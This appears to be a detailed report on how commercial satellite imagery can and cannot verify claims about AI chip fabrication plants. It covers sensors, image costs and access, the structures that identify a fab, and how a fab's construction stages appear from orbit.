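# Verifying chip plants with commercial satellite imagery: what can and cannot be seen from orbit

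## Chip plants and the claims a verifier has to test

A semiconductor fabrication plant, or fab, makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. A small group of fabs supplies nearly all the processors that train and run large AI systems. Governments and researchers who want to limit or track that computing power need to know where the fabs are, who runs them and how much they produce. Operators publish some of this information and keep the rest secret. Outsiders can use commercial satellite imagery to check some of it independently, because a fab is a large building with conspicuous utilities and takes years to build. The images do not show the machines inside, so how much outsiders can verify depends on the specific claim.

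### From the design office to the data center

An AI chip starts as a layout on a computer. The largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) work in ordinary offices and own no advanced fabs. They send the layout to a foundry, a company that manufactures other firms' chips. For the most advanced processors, the foundry is nearly always TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company.

A fab's main production space is the cleanroom, a sealed, filtered space where machines build up the circuits on each wafer in layers over months. Much of the rest of the site supports the cleanroom, including air handling, gas and chemical stores, water treatment and a substation. Engineers label each generation of manufacturing with a process node, such as 28 nm or 7 nm. Smaller numbers mean more advanced manufacturing, though they stopped matching any measurable feature of the chip long ago. The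 usual measure of a fab's capacity is wafer starts per month, the number of wafers it begins to process each month. A finished wafer carries a grid of identical chips, each called a die once it is cut out. The yield is the share of dies that work.

Most AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, names three producers in *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026): SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. They make the memory dies in their own fabs and then stack them.

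Advanced packaging joins processor dies and memory stacks into one AI chip. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Packaging plants also have cleanrooms, usually with less strict requirements, and from outside the plants can look like any large electronics factory. Technicians test the dies before packaging and the complete chip afterwards, often in the same building. Server assembly needs only a conventional factory. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), which follows an Nvidia processor through these steps, names Hon Hai and Wistron as typical assemblers. The servers then go to a data center, a building full of computers with heavy power and cooling equipment.

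Epoch AI estimates that fabrication of the processor dies happens roughly 16 weeks before the chip ships, and packaging roughly 8 weeks before. Someone who could count dies at the fab would therefore know about new computing power months before it reached a data center.

### Why governance proposals look at fabs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the case for governing AI through its hardware. Large-scale AI is detectable because it takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Physical chips are much easier to withhold than algorithms or trained models. Computing power is also easy to measure and report, and a few firms dominate several key steps of chip production, including fabrication.

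*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favors tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centers. It argues that covert data centers may be hard to detect and that better distributed training will let many scattered sites work as one, whereas the supply chain is narrow enough to watch. Attempts to count chips by finding data centers give this argument some support. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has identified the facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and has traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, so a fuller search would find more, but all of the chips were made in fabs.

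Advanced fabs are few largely because they cost so much. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* puts the cost of building and equipping a 2 nm plant at $25 billion to $35 billion. That is around half of the $60 billion to $64 billion that TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, expects to invest in 2026.

Advanced fabs are harder to count than to price. The *World Fab Forecast* (2026) from SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, covers over 1,600 facilities that process wafers, including more than 145 future plants or lines. Most of these have little to do with AI. SEMI's narrower list for 300 mm wafers, the size that advanced fabs use, has 404 facilities and lines, according to EMSNow's *Strong AI and Advanced Node Demand to Propel Semiconductor Equipment Investments*. For production at 7 nm and below, SEMI counts wafers rather than plants, with 850,000 a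 month in 2024 and a forecast of 1.4 million in 2028. SemiMedia's *Global 300mm fab capacity to hit record by 2028* (2025) reports that SEMI expected the total to pass one million in 2026. If an advanced plant handles 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month (a rough range, for scale only), a million wafers a month would require 20 to 50 plants. Koopmanschap and Barten write of "only a handful" of fabs, which seems fair for the plants that make AI processors but too low for advanced fabs overall.

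The number of plants is also growing. DonanımHaber's *TSMC, 2 nm'de gaza basıyor* reports that Hou Yung-ching told TSMC's 2026 technology symposium that five 2 nm fabs were coming into operation and that the company planned to build or expand nine fabs every year. WinFuture's *TSMC-Planungen* (2026) describes filings in which TSMC considers another 2 nm plant in Brazos County, Texas, with construction from 2027 to 2031. A site under construction for four years is hard to miss, but following nine projects a year at one company takes a lot of work.

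However, most of what advanced fabs make is not for AI. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four big designers took more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply (by value), but only about 12% of the wafers at 3 to 5 nm, the nodes of current AI processors. Phones, PCs and networking equipment accounted for much of the remainder. Epoch AI puts the year's total at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, a rough figure because it comes from dividing TSMC's revenue by estimated wafer prices and scaling up for other producers. If these estimates are right, the AI chips of all four companies needed only about 32,000 to 35,000 wafers a month, which one large plant could in principle supply.

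### One declaration, six questions

Suppose a government declares that a plant makes 28 nm chips, at 20,000 wafers a month. The example is invented, but an agreement on chip production might well call for such declarations. This declaration contains several claims, and satellite images help test some much more than others. The questions below cover each claim, starting with the easiest to check with imagery.

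1. **Does the plant exist?** A usable declaration comes with a location, and an image shows whether a building of plausible size and type stands there. An empty field would refute the whole declaration.

2. **How far is it built?** A series of images can date the foundations, the shell and the outdoor utilities. The word "makes" implies a finished plant, so a shell without a roof would contradict it.

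3. **Who runs it?** The invented declaration does not say. An image may show that a plant sits inside a known company's campus, but ownership and control are matters of record, and a verifier has to look for them in documents. The answer has legal weight. The United States keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence, and a listed company has a motive to obtain its machines through a plant that carries someone else's name. How hard this question is varies a lot: it is trivial for TSMC's main sites and may be very hard for a new firm with obscure shareholders.

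4. **Is it operating?** Vehicles, vapour from cooling equipment and warm roofs all suggest activity. They are weaker evidence of production, because a cleanroom needs filtered, temperature-controlled air whether it holds many wafers or few.

5. **What process node does it run?** The node depends on the machines and the process recipes inside the cleanroom. It can also change. Evertiq's *TSMC to build another 3nm fab in Tainan* (2026) reports that TSMC is moving some of its 5 nm capacity over to 3 nm, and a conversion of that sort need not alter the outline of a building. For the invented plant nearly everything hangs on this point. At 28 nm it is irrelevant to frontier AI. If it could start the same 20,000 wafers a month at a 5 nm-class node, it would match well over half of the wafer supply behind the four big designers' AI chips in 2025. (A plant converted to a more advanced node would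 probably handle fewer wafers, since each one needs more processing.)

6. **How many AI chips does it make, and for whom?** The declaration implies that the answer is none, at least of the advanced kind. To test a positive figure, a verifier would need to know several quantities that have no outward sign:

   AI chips per month = wafer starts for AI × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip

A processor die of 800 square millimetres, close to the largest that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, fits about 65 times on a 300 mm wafer. If all 20,000 monthly wafers carried such dies, the plant would make 1.04 million working dies a month at a yield of 80%, or 650,000 at 50%. Some AI chips contain two large dies, which would halve both figures. The estimate therefore runs from 325,000 to 1.04 million chips a month before packaging losses, and the building would look the same from orbit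 anywhere in that range. Imagery also doesn't show who the customers are, because their names are in contracts and shipping papers.

### Finding, monitoring and verifying

People use "verification" loosely for at least three tasks. Finding means locating a plant that nobody has reported. Monitoring means watching a known plant for changes such as a new building or a long shutdown. Verifying, in the strict sense, means testing a particular claim, such as the 28 nm declaration. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) covers all three. It lists surveillance for the construction of new advanced fabs, inspections to check that existing fabs keep to permitted designs or quantities, and the use of satellite images and electricity data to confirm that a fab has shut down. A shutdown is relatively easy to test from outside, since any sustained activity would count against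 the claim.

In arms control, a site is declared if a party to an agreement has reported it and undeclared otherwise. National technical means are ways of checking compliance without access to the other country's territory, and satellites are the standard example. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts that early safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

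Baker then identifies three ways a state could produce AI chips in secret. It could report its machines honestly but understate their output, put undeclared machines into a declared fab, or build an undeclared fab. He proposes national technical means only for undeclared fabs, to look for signs of construction. To detect understated output, he proposes instruments on the machines, records of material purchases and checks on everything that leaves the site. To find hidden machines, he proposes that inspectors enter the fab and compare its rooms with the declared layout. Under this scheme, satellites would mainly help find undeclared fabs and would do very little to check production figures.

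Koopmanschap and Barten hold that a covert fab cannot make frontier AI chips today, because such a plant is too large and complex to build in secret, and they expect this to stay true for some years. That is plausible, given the prices and building times above, but it applies only to hidden plants. A state that wanted unreported AI chips could build a fab openly, declare it as a 28 nm plant and run a more advanced process in it. Images would confirm the plant's existence and construction progress, but the false claim would be about the process, which is what images are worst at testing. Koopmanschap and Barten propose two measures that do not rely on images: halting production at any fab that inspectors cannot track, and restricting transfers of chipmaking machines.

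Some of the literature is more optimistic about satellites than its evidence supports. The summary of *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) says that remote sensing can detect unauthorised semiconductor manufacturing by its visual and thermal signatures. But the paper's discussion of the method deals with data centers, which can be identified by their cooling units and the heat of their processors, and it offers no comparable signature for a fab. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks satellite images among the less robust supplements to stronger methods such as monitoring devices on chips and interviews with staff. That paper covers the use of AI chips, not their manufacture, but the case for modest claims about satellites is at least as strong for fabs.

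Wasil and colleagues propose inspecting chip plants. An inspector could learn a lot about which chips a plant can produce by checking for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and could estimate the maximum number of chips from the number of lithography machines or the floor area. Satellite images can approximate only the floor area, which sets an upper limit on output. If the building is too small for 20,000 wafer starts a month, a declaration of that figure is false, but a building with ample room could be running 20,000 or 5,000, or its cleanroom could still be half empty.

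## Choosing sensors and obtaining satellite images

One sharp overhead image is enough to measure the floor area of a suspected fab. Dating its construction takes a series of images, which can be much coarser, and checking whether its cooling equipment is warm takes a different type of sensor. According to the OECD, 472 Earth observation satellites were in orbit in 2024, and private operators ran 270 of them.

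### What each sensor records

Electro-optical satellites record reflected sunlight in visible and near-infrared light, so their images look like ordinary photographs. The detail depends mainly on the ground sample distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers. Airbus and Vantor (formerly Maxar) sell images at about 30 cm, enough to show vehicles and large rooftop equipment. The OECD notes that a 10 cm commercial sensor went into orbit in March 2025, but a launch does not guarantee that images are for sale, so a verifier should plan around 30 to 50 cm. Satellites can now observe the same spot several times a day, but no single customer should count on that rate because customers compete for the satellites' time.

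Two public programmes provide coarser images for free. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites cover most land about every five days at 10 m, and the American Landsat satellites offer 30 m images with an archive going back decades. These series are useful for dating large changes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives an example from Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from 14 October 2024 showed the perimeter of a data center site and a dark line inside it, one day before the developer announced that it had broken ground. Only a sharper image, taken a month later, showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

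A verifier can also use free images to decide when to buy a better one. Planet Labs, an American operator, describes a pilot project for Slovenia's civil protection agency in which software scans free European images and Planet's daily ones for changes, then automatically orders a high-resolution image. The pilot concerns wildfires, but the same routine would suit a building site.

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellite sends out microwave pulses and records the echoes as it moves along its orbit. A longer antenna would give a sharper image, so a computer combines echoes from many positions as if one very long antenna had received them. SAR works at night because it doesn't rely on sunlight, and in cloudy weather because microwaves pass through cloud. The images can be very detailed. *Eyes Wide Open* (O'Connor and Curlee, 2024) reproduces one with 16 cm resolution that the American company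 Umbra released in 2023. Radar images are still harder to read than photographs of the same resolution, because metal edges and corners return strong echoes, smooth surfaces reflect the pulse away and look black, and random speckle covers the whole scene. For a fab, radar is most useful for confirming that a building went up during a cloudy season.

Thermal infrared sensors measure the heat that surfaces emit, which can indicate that equipment is running. They have usually been too coarse for single buildings. Landsat's thermal pixels are 100 m wide, and Hydrosat (2026) plans to launch the first two of its satellites with 25 m pixels in 2027. The sharpest commercial option is HotSat-2, from the British company SatVu, at 3.5 m. The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026) calls SatVu's cameras 30 times more powerful than Landsat's, which is roughly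 the ratio of their pixel widths.

HotSat-2 is delivering data. It launched on 30 March 2026, and SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presented the satellite's first images on 7 May. SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026) reports that commercial service began on 29 June, and SatNow's *SatVu Begins Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Imaging Satellite* describes this as the start of routine tasking and delivery to customers. Both articles relay the company's announcement. The World Meteorological Organization's *Satellite* entry of 1 July also lists HotSat-2 as operational.

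A two-year monitoring plan should not depend on HotSat-2 alone, because the satellite's predecessor, HotSat-1, stopped working in December 2023, about six months after launch. The European Space Agency says HotSat-1 could image the same place every one to two days, and HotSat-2 flies at a similar altitude. SatVu intends to launch HotSat-3 later in 2026 and to have ten or more satellites within two to three years. SatNews says that many satellites would allow up to 20 observations of important sites a day.

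HotSat-2's thermal images show the outer surface of a roof, not the inside of the building, despite The National's headline. Good insulation hides much of what happens underneath, and bare metal emits little infrared, so it can look colder than it is. A roof at midday is warm whether or not anything is running below it, so night images are usually better evidence. HotSat-2 can take them because it crosses the equator at noon local time on one half of its orbit and near midnight on the other. Thick cloud blocks thermal infrared just as it blocks visible light, although SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises monitoring "regardless of weather".

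SatVu's results so far are only loosely relevant to fabs. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* quotes a company executive saying that images of data centers can show that air conditioning has come on or that a substation is giving off heat. The best-known result from HotSat-2 is an image of a Cuban refinery operating on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced its first products from domestic crude. That is a success, but a refinery's furnaces and flares are far hotter than anything on the roof of a chip plant.

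### How much fits in a pixel

A fab building could plausibly measure 100 m by 200 m, and a cooling fan could be 4 m across. The building would cover 20,000 square metres, so the number of pixels on it is 20,000 divided by the area of one pixel in square metres.

| Ground sample distance | Pixels on the building | Pixels across the fan | What an analyst can recognise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30 m (Landsat) | about 22 | 0.13 | Cleared land, a large new structure |
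| 10 m (Sentinel-2) | 200 | 0.4 | Outline of the building, main roads, approximate date of the roof |
| 3.5 m (HotSat-2, heat only) | about 1,600 | 1.1 | Warm and cool parts of a roof or equipment yard |
| 0.5 m | 80,000 | 8 | Rows of large fans, transformers, vehicles |
| 0.3 m | about 222,000 | 13 | The same with clearer edges, and some smaller fans |

An object can affect a pixel without being recognisable in it. Suppose the air above the 4 m fan warms its surface to 20 degrees above the surroundings. The fan has an area of about 12.6 square metres, so it fills 0.13% of a Landsat thermal pixel and raises the average by roughly 0.03 degrees, too little to be useful. A HotSat-2 pixel covers 12.25 square metres, nearly the same area as the fan. If the fan is split evenly across four pixels, each reads about 5 degrees warmer. An analyst would see a warm spot but could not tell from its shape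 that it was a fan.

An object usually has to span several pixels to be recognizable. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a resolution of 50 cm or better for identifying the main features of a data center, including the large circular fans of cooling towers. The smaller fans on air-cooled chillers generally become distinct only at resolutions finer than 30 cm, since a 1 m fan spans two pixels at 50 cm and only about three at 30 cm. Counting small equipment therefore requires images near the limit of what the main suppliers offer.

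### What two years of images cost

The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial electro-optical images at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Photographing a 2-square-kilometre site monthly for two years would require 48 square kilometres of images. These would cost $720 at the bottom of the range and $14,400 if "several hundred" is taken to mean $300.

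The same report says that recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, far more than the $30 that 2 square kilometres would cost at $15 per square kilometre. Minimum order sizes explain much of the gap. However small the site, sellers commonly bill for at least 25 square kilometres for an archive image and sometimes for 100 when a satellite has to take a new one. These minimums vary by supplier, and some online platforms sell smaller areas, so the table below is best used as a basis for requesting quotes.

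| Area billed per image | 24 images at $15 per sq km | 24 images at $300 per sq km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 sq km (the site alone) | $720 | $14,400 |
| 25 sq km | $9,000 | $180,000 |
| 100 sq km | $36,000 | $720,000 |

Sellers may also charge for priority, for a guarantee against cloud cover, and for the right to share or publish the image. Sharing rights matter for verification because evidence is unlikely to persuade the other side if they aren't allowed to see it.

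Monthly purchases are rarely necessary. A verifier could spend less by following the site with free Sentinel-2 images and buying one sharp image each quarter. With a 25 square kilometre minimum, eight quarterly images would cost $3,000 at the lower rate and $60,000 at the higher one. Waiting also helps, because older images are easier to obtain than new ones. If the free images show that a roof appeared in March, the verifier can search the archives for a sharp image from that month, though there may not be one.

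### Cloud, angle, shadow and gaps

Cloud is the most common reason for a missing image, and Taiwan, where most of the leading fabs are, is often cloudy. If a satellite passes six times a month and each pass has a 30% chance of a clear view, the chance of at least one clear image that month is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88%. With a 10% chance per pass, it falls to 47%. The real odds are worse because cloudy days tend to come in runs. For someone watching a building that takes years to finish, the main benefit of a high revisit rate is that it gives more chances of a clear image.

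Satellites often photograph a site at an angle to get an image sooner. At 30 degrees from the vertical, a nominal 0.5 m pixel covers roughly 0.58 m by 0.67 m (ignoring the curvature of the Earth). Tall buildings also appear to lean. The roof of a 30 m building shifts by about 17 m relative to its base, enough to hide a row of equipment behind the wall and to distort a careless measurement of the footprint. Two images taken from different angles can therefore seem to show changes that did not happen.

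Shadows hide equipment, but they also let an analyst calculate a building's height. On level ground, the height equals the length of the shadow multiplied by the tangent of the sun's elevation. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, for example, a 52 m shadow means the building is about 30 m tall. Shadows also make thin structures visible, such as the steel frames in a substation.

Image archives have gaps even where the sky is clear. The Federation of American Scientists assembled eight images of the Ajman site dated between May 2024 and November 2025, six from Google Earth and two from Sentinel-2. The intervals between them range from 13 days to more than five months. Images five months apart can show that something happened between the two dates, but not exactly when it happened. A missing month is weak evidence of concealment, because satellite operators photograph the places that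 customers ask for.

### Records that others can check

A picture in a report has usually passed through several hands, and its date is easy to get wrong. The Federation of American Scientists' report includes an annotated image of xAI's data center in Memphis that illustrates the problem. The satellite took the picture in April 2023, the local utility published its annotations in July 2024, and the credit line reads 2025. Only the first date says anything about the state of the ground. A useful record would contain:

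- the satellite, the supplier's identifier for the scene, and the time of capture in universal time;
- the coordinates of the site, the ground sample distance, the viewing angle and the height of the sun;
- the supplier, the order date and the terms on sharing;
- every change since delivery, such as cropping, sharpening, or merging of colour and black-and-white data;
- the original file, stored apart from any annotated copy, with a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file).

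Google Earth is convenient for a first look but a poor final source, partly because it does not display the exact resolution of its images.

A hash proves that a file has not changed since someone computed the hash, but not that the original image was genuine. The OECD reports several fake satellite images in 2025 that exaggerated the effects of military strikes, and it warns that some Earth observation satellites send signals without authentication, which leaves their images open to spoofing. The best defence is a second source, such as the Sentinel-2 scene for the same week, which anyone can download to check whether a building of that outline was there. This will expose an invented building, but not small invented details such as a few fans.

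### Who can withhold an image

A US company needs a licence from the Department of Commerce to operate an imaging satellite. O'Connor and Curlee describe how the conditions have loosened. In 2006 operators had to wait 24 hours before releasing 82 cm images to anyone the government had not approved. A 2020 reform introduced tiers, with minimal limits on less capable systems, and made most restrictions temporary. Limits on resolution expired in 2023. O'Connor and Curlee judge that by 2024 technology constrained American sellers more than regulation did.

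Other countries have similar powers over their own operators, but not many use them. The OECD lists Canada, France, Germany, Japan and the United States as the members that had explicit rules in 2024. These rules give a government no control over foreign satellites that photograph its fabs. American regulations also require licensed companies to make images of a country's territory available to its government on reasonable commercial terms, subject to security exceptions. A state accused on the basis of an American image could therefore buy the image and have its own analysts examine it.

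Providers can withhold images without any new regulation, as Planet did in 2026. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Planet delayed its images of the Middle East by 96 hours and then by 14 days, as The American Bazaar's *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (2026) reports. On 4 April it told customers that it would withhold the images indefinitely. In the email, quoted in The Free Press Journal's *Eyes in the sky go dark*, Planet said that the US government had asked all providers to do this "voluntarily". The policy covered images taken since 9 March, so customers who had not saved copies lost access to part of the archive. Planet made exceptions case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest.

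Vantor, by contrast, told Reuters that the government had not contacted it (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). The company has long reserved the right to restrict who may order new images or buy old ones during a conflict, and it was applying that policy to parts of the Middle East. SatVu has a narrower policy of not selling to countries under British trade embargoes, such as Russia.

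Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, told GIJN for *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) that even a two-week delay lowered the certainty it could reach quickly. A delay that short would hardly matter for a fab under construction, but an indefinite hold could matter a lot, especially in a dispute over whether a plant had shut down. Planet's hold on Middle East imagery lasted about three months, and SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported on 5 July that the company was restoring the images. A similar request during a crisis over Taiwan would cover the world's most important concentration of advanced fabs.

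Chinese operators are an increasingly serious alternative. Changguang Satellite, of Changchun, passed 100 satellites in orbit in 2023 with its Jilin-1 constellation. In June 2026, after the United States had sanctioned it for allegedly helping Iran, the company published detailed images of the Nvidia and Apple headquarters in California. A spokesman called the release routine and said that Jilin-1 imagery was publicly available (Zhang 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*). American sanctions may make it unlawful for many verifiers to pay Changguang, and Beijing could ask it to withhold images of Chinese fabs, much as Washington asked Planet. Where its images are available, they are still a valuable cross-check, because neither government can easily dismiss pictures of a new building as the other's forgery if an American and a Chinese company independently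 show it.

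## Identifying a chip fab and following its construction

A verifier with a sharp image of the right place still has to decide whether the buildings are a chip fab. Satellites can't see the cleanroom, so the verifier has to look at the structures that serve it. Several companies that sought federal subsidies for American fabs went through public environmental reviews, which describe these structures. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2025) is unusually detailed. It describes four memory-chip fabs that Micron plans to build in a row near Syracuse, and gives areas for nearly every structure and heights for some.

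### What stands on a fab site

The table converts the department's figures to metric units and gives them per fab. The last column is a rough estimate based on how many pixels each structure would need.

| Structure | Ground covered | Height | Image needed to recognise it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main fab building | 111,000 sq m | 45 m | 10 m for the outline, 0.5 m for roof equipment |
| Central utility building | 41,000 sq m | 22 m | 0.5 m |
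| Bulk gas yard | 42,000 sq m | 52 m (columns) | 0.5 to 1 m |
| Water and wastewater treatment | 57,000 sq m | not given | 0.5 to 1 m |
| Biological wastewater treatment | 17,000 sq m | not given | 0.5 to 1 m |
| Chemical and gas stores (a pair) | 49,000 sq m | not given | 0.5 m, and often ambiguous |
| Substation | 16,000 sq m | not given | 0.5 m |
| Chip-testing building | 17,000 sq m | not given | Hard to recognise at any resolution |

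(The areas for water treatment and chemical stores match the department's totals only if they apply to each location and each pair of buildings, so the table treats them that way.)

The main fab building is the easiest to find. Even in a free Sentinel-2 image, it would cover about 1,100 pixels, more than five times as many as the 100 m by 200 m building in the earlier pixel example. Its roof is large, flat and usually pale, but so are the roofs of many other buildings, so height is a better clue. A cleanroom typically has fans and filters above it and pumps and pipes below, which makes the building tall. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, a 45 m fab casts a 78 m shadow, while an ordinary warehouse, which might reach 12 m, casts a 21 m shadow.

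A fab's cleanroom is smaller than its roof. In Micron's planned New York fabs, the cleanroom would take up half of each building's footprint. NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* gives the same proportion for the company's Idaho fab. According to ENR's *Pulse* (2023), the Idaho building would have four storeys and about 450,000 square metres of floor, of which the cleanroom is only 12%. Multiplying the footprint by the number of storeys would therefore overestimate the cleanroom's area eightfold. Both plans are Micron's, so the 50% figure is a starting point and may not hold elsewhere.

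Each New York fab would have a central utility building beside it for heating and cooling equipment, air compressors, electrical equipment and emergency generators. The building could be mistaken for a workshop because its machinery would be indoors. The cooling towers on or near such a building, which release the plant's heat to the air, are easier to recognise. Their large fans sit in rectangular or square clusters, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

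The bulk gas yard is probably the most distinctive part of the site. Fabs use a lot of nitrogen, along with oxygen and argon, and Micron plans to separate all three from air, which it considers more efficient than trucking them in. The process cools air until it liquefies and then distils it in columns. At 52 m, these would be taller than the fab and cast a 90 m shadow under the same 30-degree sun. Other fabs receive gas by pipeline or truck and have only a row of storage tanks.

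Water treatment takes up a lot of land at a chip plant. Micron's water works would cover about two-thirds as much ground as the fab. They include equipment that purifies incoming water until it is clean enough to rinse wafers, equipment that treats wastewater, and a biological treatment plant where microbes break down organic waste. Open basins and round settling tanks are easy to spot, but Micron plans to put much of this equipment in buildings, some with solar panels on the roof.

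The exhaust equipment is more closely tied to chipmaking. Trinity Consultants' *Micron Clay Air Permit Application / Modeling Report* (2025) lists acid and ammonia scrubbers, which wash the exhaust with liquid, and thermal oxidizers, which burn off solvent vapours. From above, scrubbers usually appear as rows of cylinders or boxes joined by thick ducts, with stacks a metre or more wide. Telling them from ordinary ventilation may require a 30 cm image. Intel's plants in Oregon have similar equipment. In the State of Oregon's emission limits for those plants, scrubbers account for 57% of the nitrogen oxides, and emergency generators and fire pumps for 13%. Micron intends to put enclosures around rooftop equipment to reduce noise, which could hide some of it.

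Each of Micron's New York fabs would have its own substation on the north side. An open-air substation is a flat grey yard with steel frames and box-shaped transformers. The Federation of American Scientists notes that operators in hot, dry countries may put the equipment indoors. Power lines are also an unreliable guide, since Micron's grid connection would include eight underground ducts.

The chemical stores would stand in pairs between neighbouring fabs. Seen alone, they would look like ordinary industrial sheds, so an analyst would identify them more by position than by shape. The fabs would share one orientation and floor level, and crews would join each new fab to the last, forming a continuous "spine". The links between fabs, including the enclosed bridges that carry wafers at some sites, are so narrow that an analyst would need an image with half-metre resolution to see them.

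### Telling a fab from other large plants

The utility yards, treatment works and chemical stores in the table cover about 222,000 square metres per fab, twice the footprint of the fab building. Looking for them is a good first test, because a warehouse of the same size needs almost none of them. The Federation of American Scientists suggests a similar rule for data centers, that a large building with only trucks and loading areas around its edges is probably a warehouse.

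Other factories are harder to rule out. The comparison below describes typical plants, and individual sites will depart from it.

| Plant | Bulk gas supply | Water treatment | Exhaust equipment | Loading docks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip fab | Large | Large | Many scrubbers | Few |
| Display plant | Large | Large | Many scrubbers | Many |
| Solar-cell plant | Medium, often tanks only | Medium | Scrubbers | Many |
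| Battery plant | Small | Small | Solvent recovery units | Many |
| Data center | None | Small or none | Generators or turbines | Few |
| Warehouse | None | None | None | Very many |

Display plants are the closest match to chip fabs. They also build circuits in cleanrooms, but on sheets of glass instead of silicon wafers, so they need much the same utilities. The best external difference is probably the weight of what they ship. A 300 mm wafer weighs about 128 g, so the 20,000 wafers a month in the invented declaration would weigh around 2.6 tonnes, less than one truckload. A large display plant might process 100,000 sheets of glass a month, each about 10 square metres and half a millimetre thick. That is more than 1,200 tonnes of glass, which requires far more loading space. The difference is less obvious at a small display plant, or at a fab that receives many of its chemicals by truck.

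Solar-cell plants use some of the same gases and acids as chip fabs but can tolerate more dust, and many also assemble heavy panels. Battery plants need very dry air, and the equipment that recovers solvent from their coating lines can look like a fab's exhaust system. Both types of plant tend to have long, low buildings with loading docks along the sides.

Data centers, like fabs, have pale roofs, substations and cooling towers. They usually also have rows of backup generators close to the main hall. The Federation of American Scientists describes these generators as thin, evenly spaced rectangles without fans. Some data centers also have gas turbines, whose round exhaust stacks an analyst might mistake for a fab's. The size of the car park helps tell the two apart. Micron plans 11,600 parking spaces for about 9,000 workers at four fabs, whereas even a very large data center usually employs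 no more than a few hundred people once construction ends.

No single feature identifies a chip fab. Hospitals and refineries also have cooling towers, steelworks have air-separation columns, and a substation next door may belong to someone else. A tall building with few docks, a large gas supply, extensive water treatment and many scrubbers is much stronger evidence, especially where pipes or ducts visibly connect them. Few sites other than chip fabs and display plants have all of these features. They do not reveal the process node, and many fabs that make power chips or sensors would show them too.

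A missing feature is weaker evidence than a present one. A fab in a crowded science park may share its gas and water supply with its neighbours and have most of the pipes underground, so half the features used to identify a fab could be missing from the imagery.

The combination also works much better for confirming a reported location than for searching a country. Suppose a region has 1,000 large industrial plants, of which five are fabs, and an analyst recognises 90% of the fabs but also mistakes 2% of the other plants for fabs. The search would find four or five real fabs and about 20 false ones, so only about 18% of the hits would be real. These error rates are invented, and real ones could easily be worse. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find even the largest data centers from scratch, because the buildings may be too generic. Fabs have more identifying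 features, but searching for them poses the same difficulty.

### From cleared land to a closed roof

Construction is easier to follow than operation because each stage changes a large area. For data centers, the Federation of American Scientists gives the order as site clearing, planning, foundations, steel framing, roofing, cladding, outdoor equipment and commissioning. A fab follows roughly the same order but usually takes longer. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Appendix N Noise and Vibration* (2025) lists the construction machines Micron expected to need for its first New York fab, and in which months. Micron has since revised the dates, but the durations and overlaps are still useful.

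| Stage | Months after site work begins | What an image may show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearing and excavation | 0 to 6 | Bare earth, new roads, dump trucks |
| Buried utilities | 4 to 10 | Trenches, drilling rigs |
| Foundations | 9 to 17 | Concrete plant, slabs, tower cranes |
| Building erection | 13 to 31 | Tower and crawler cranes, walls, then a roof |
| Final site work | 29 to 34 | Paving machines, finished roads |

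Free images are enough for the earliest stage of construction. Work on the full New York campus would disturb about 4 square kilometres of ground, including 1.8 square kilometres of tree clearing, and Sentinel-2 images could date the start of this work to within a week or two in good weather. The site also needs about 7 million cubic metres of fill. To bring it in, Micron planned a rail yard with room for 250 wagons and a conveyor across the road. It expected to build the yard in seven months. The yard and conveyor would be early signs that the project was serious, but an analyst who watched only the future fab would miss them.

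Cranes and drilling rigs require sharper images. The plan for the first fab calls for 13 rigs to drill the foundation shafts, then six tower cranes and ten crawler cranes to work on the building. A crane's arm is thin, but its shadow can stand out in images with 50 cm resolution. Once the tower cranes are gone, the builders have probably finished lifting heavy parts into place.

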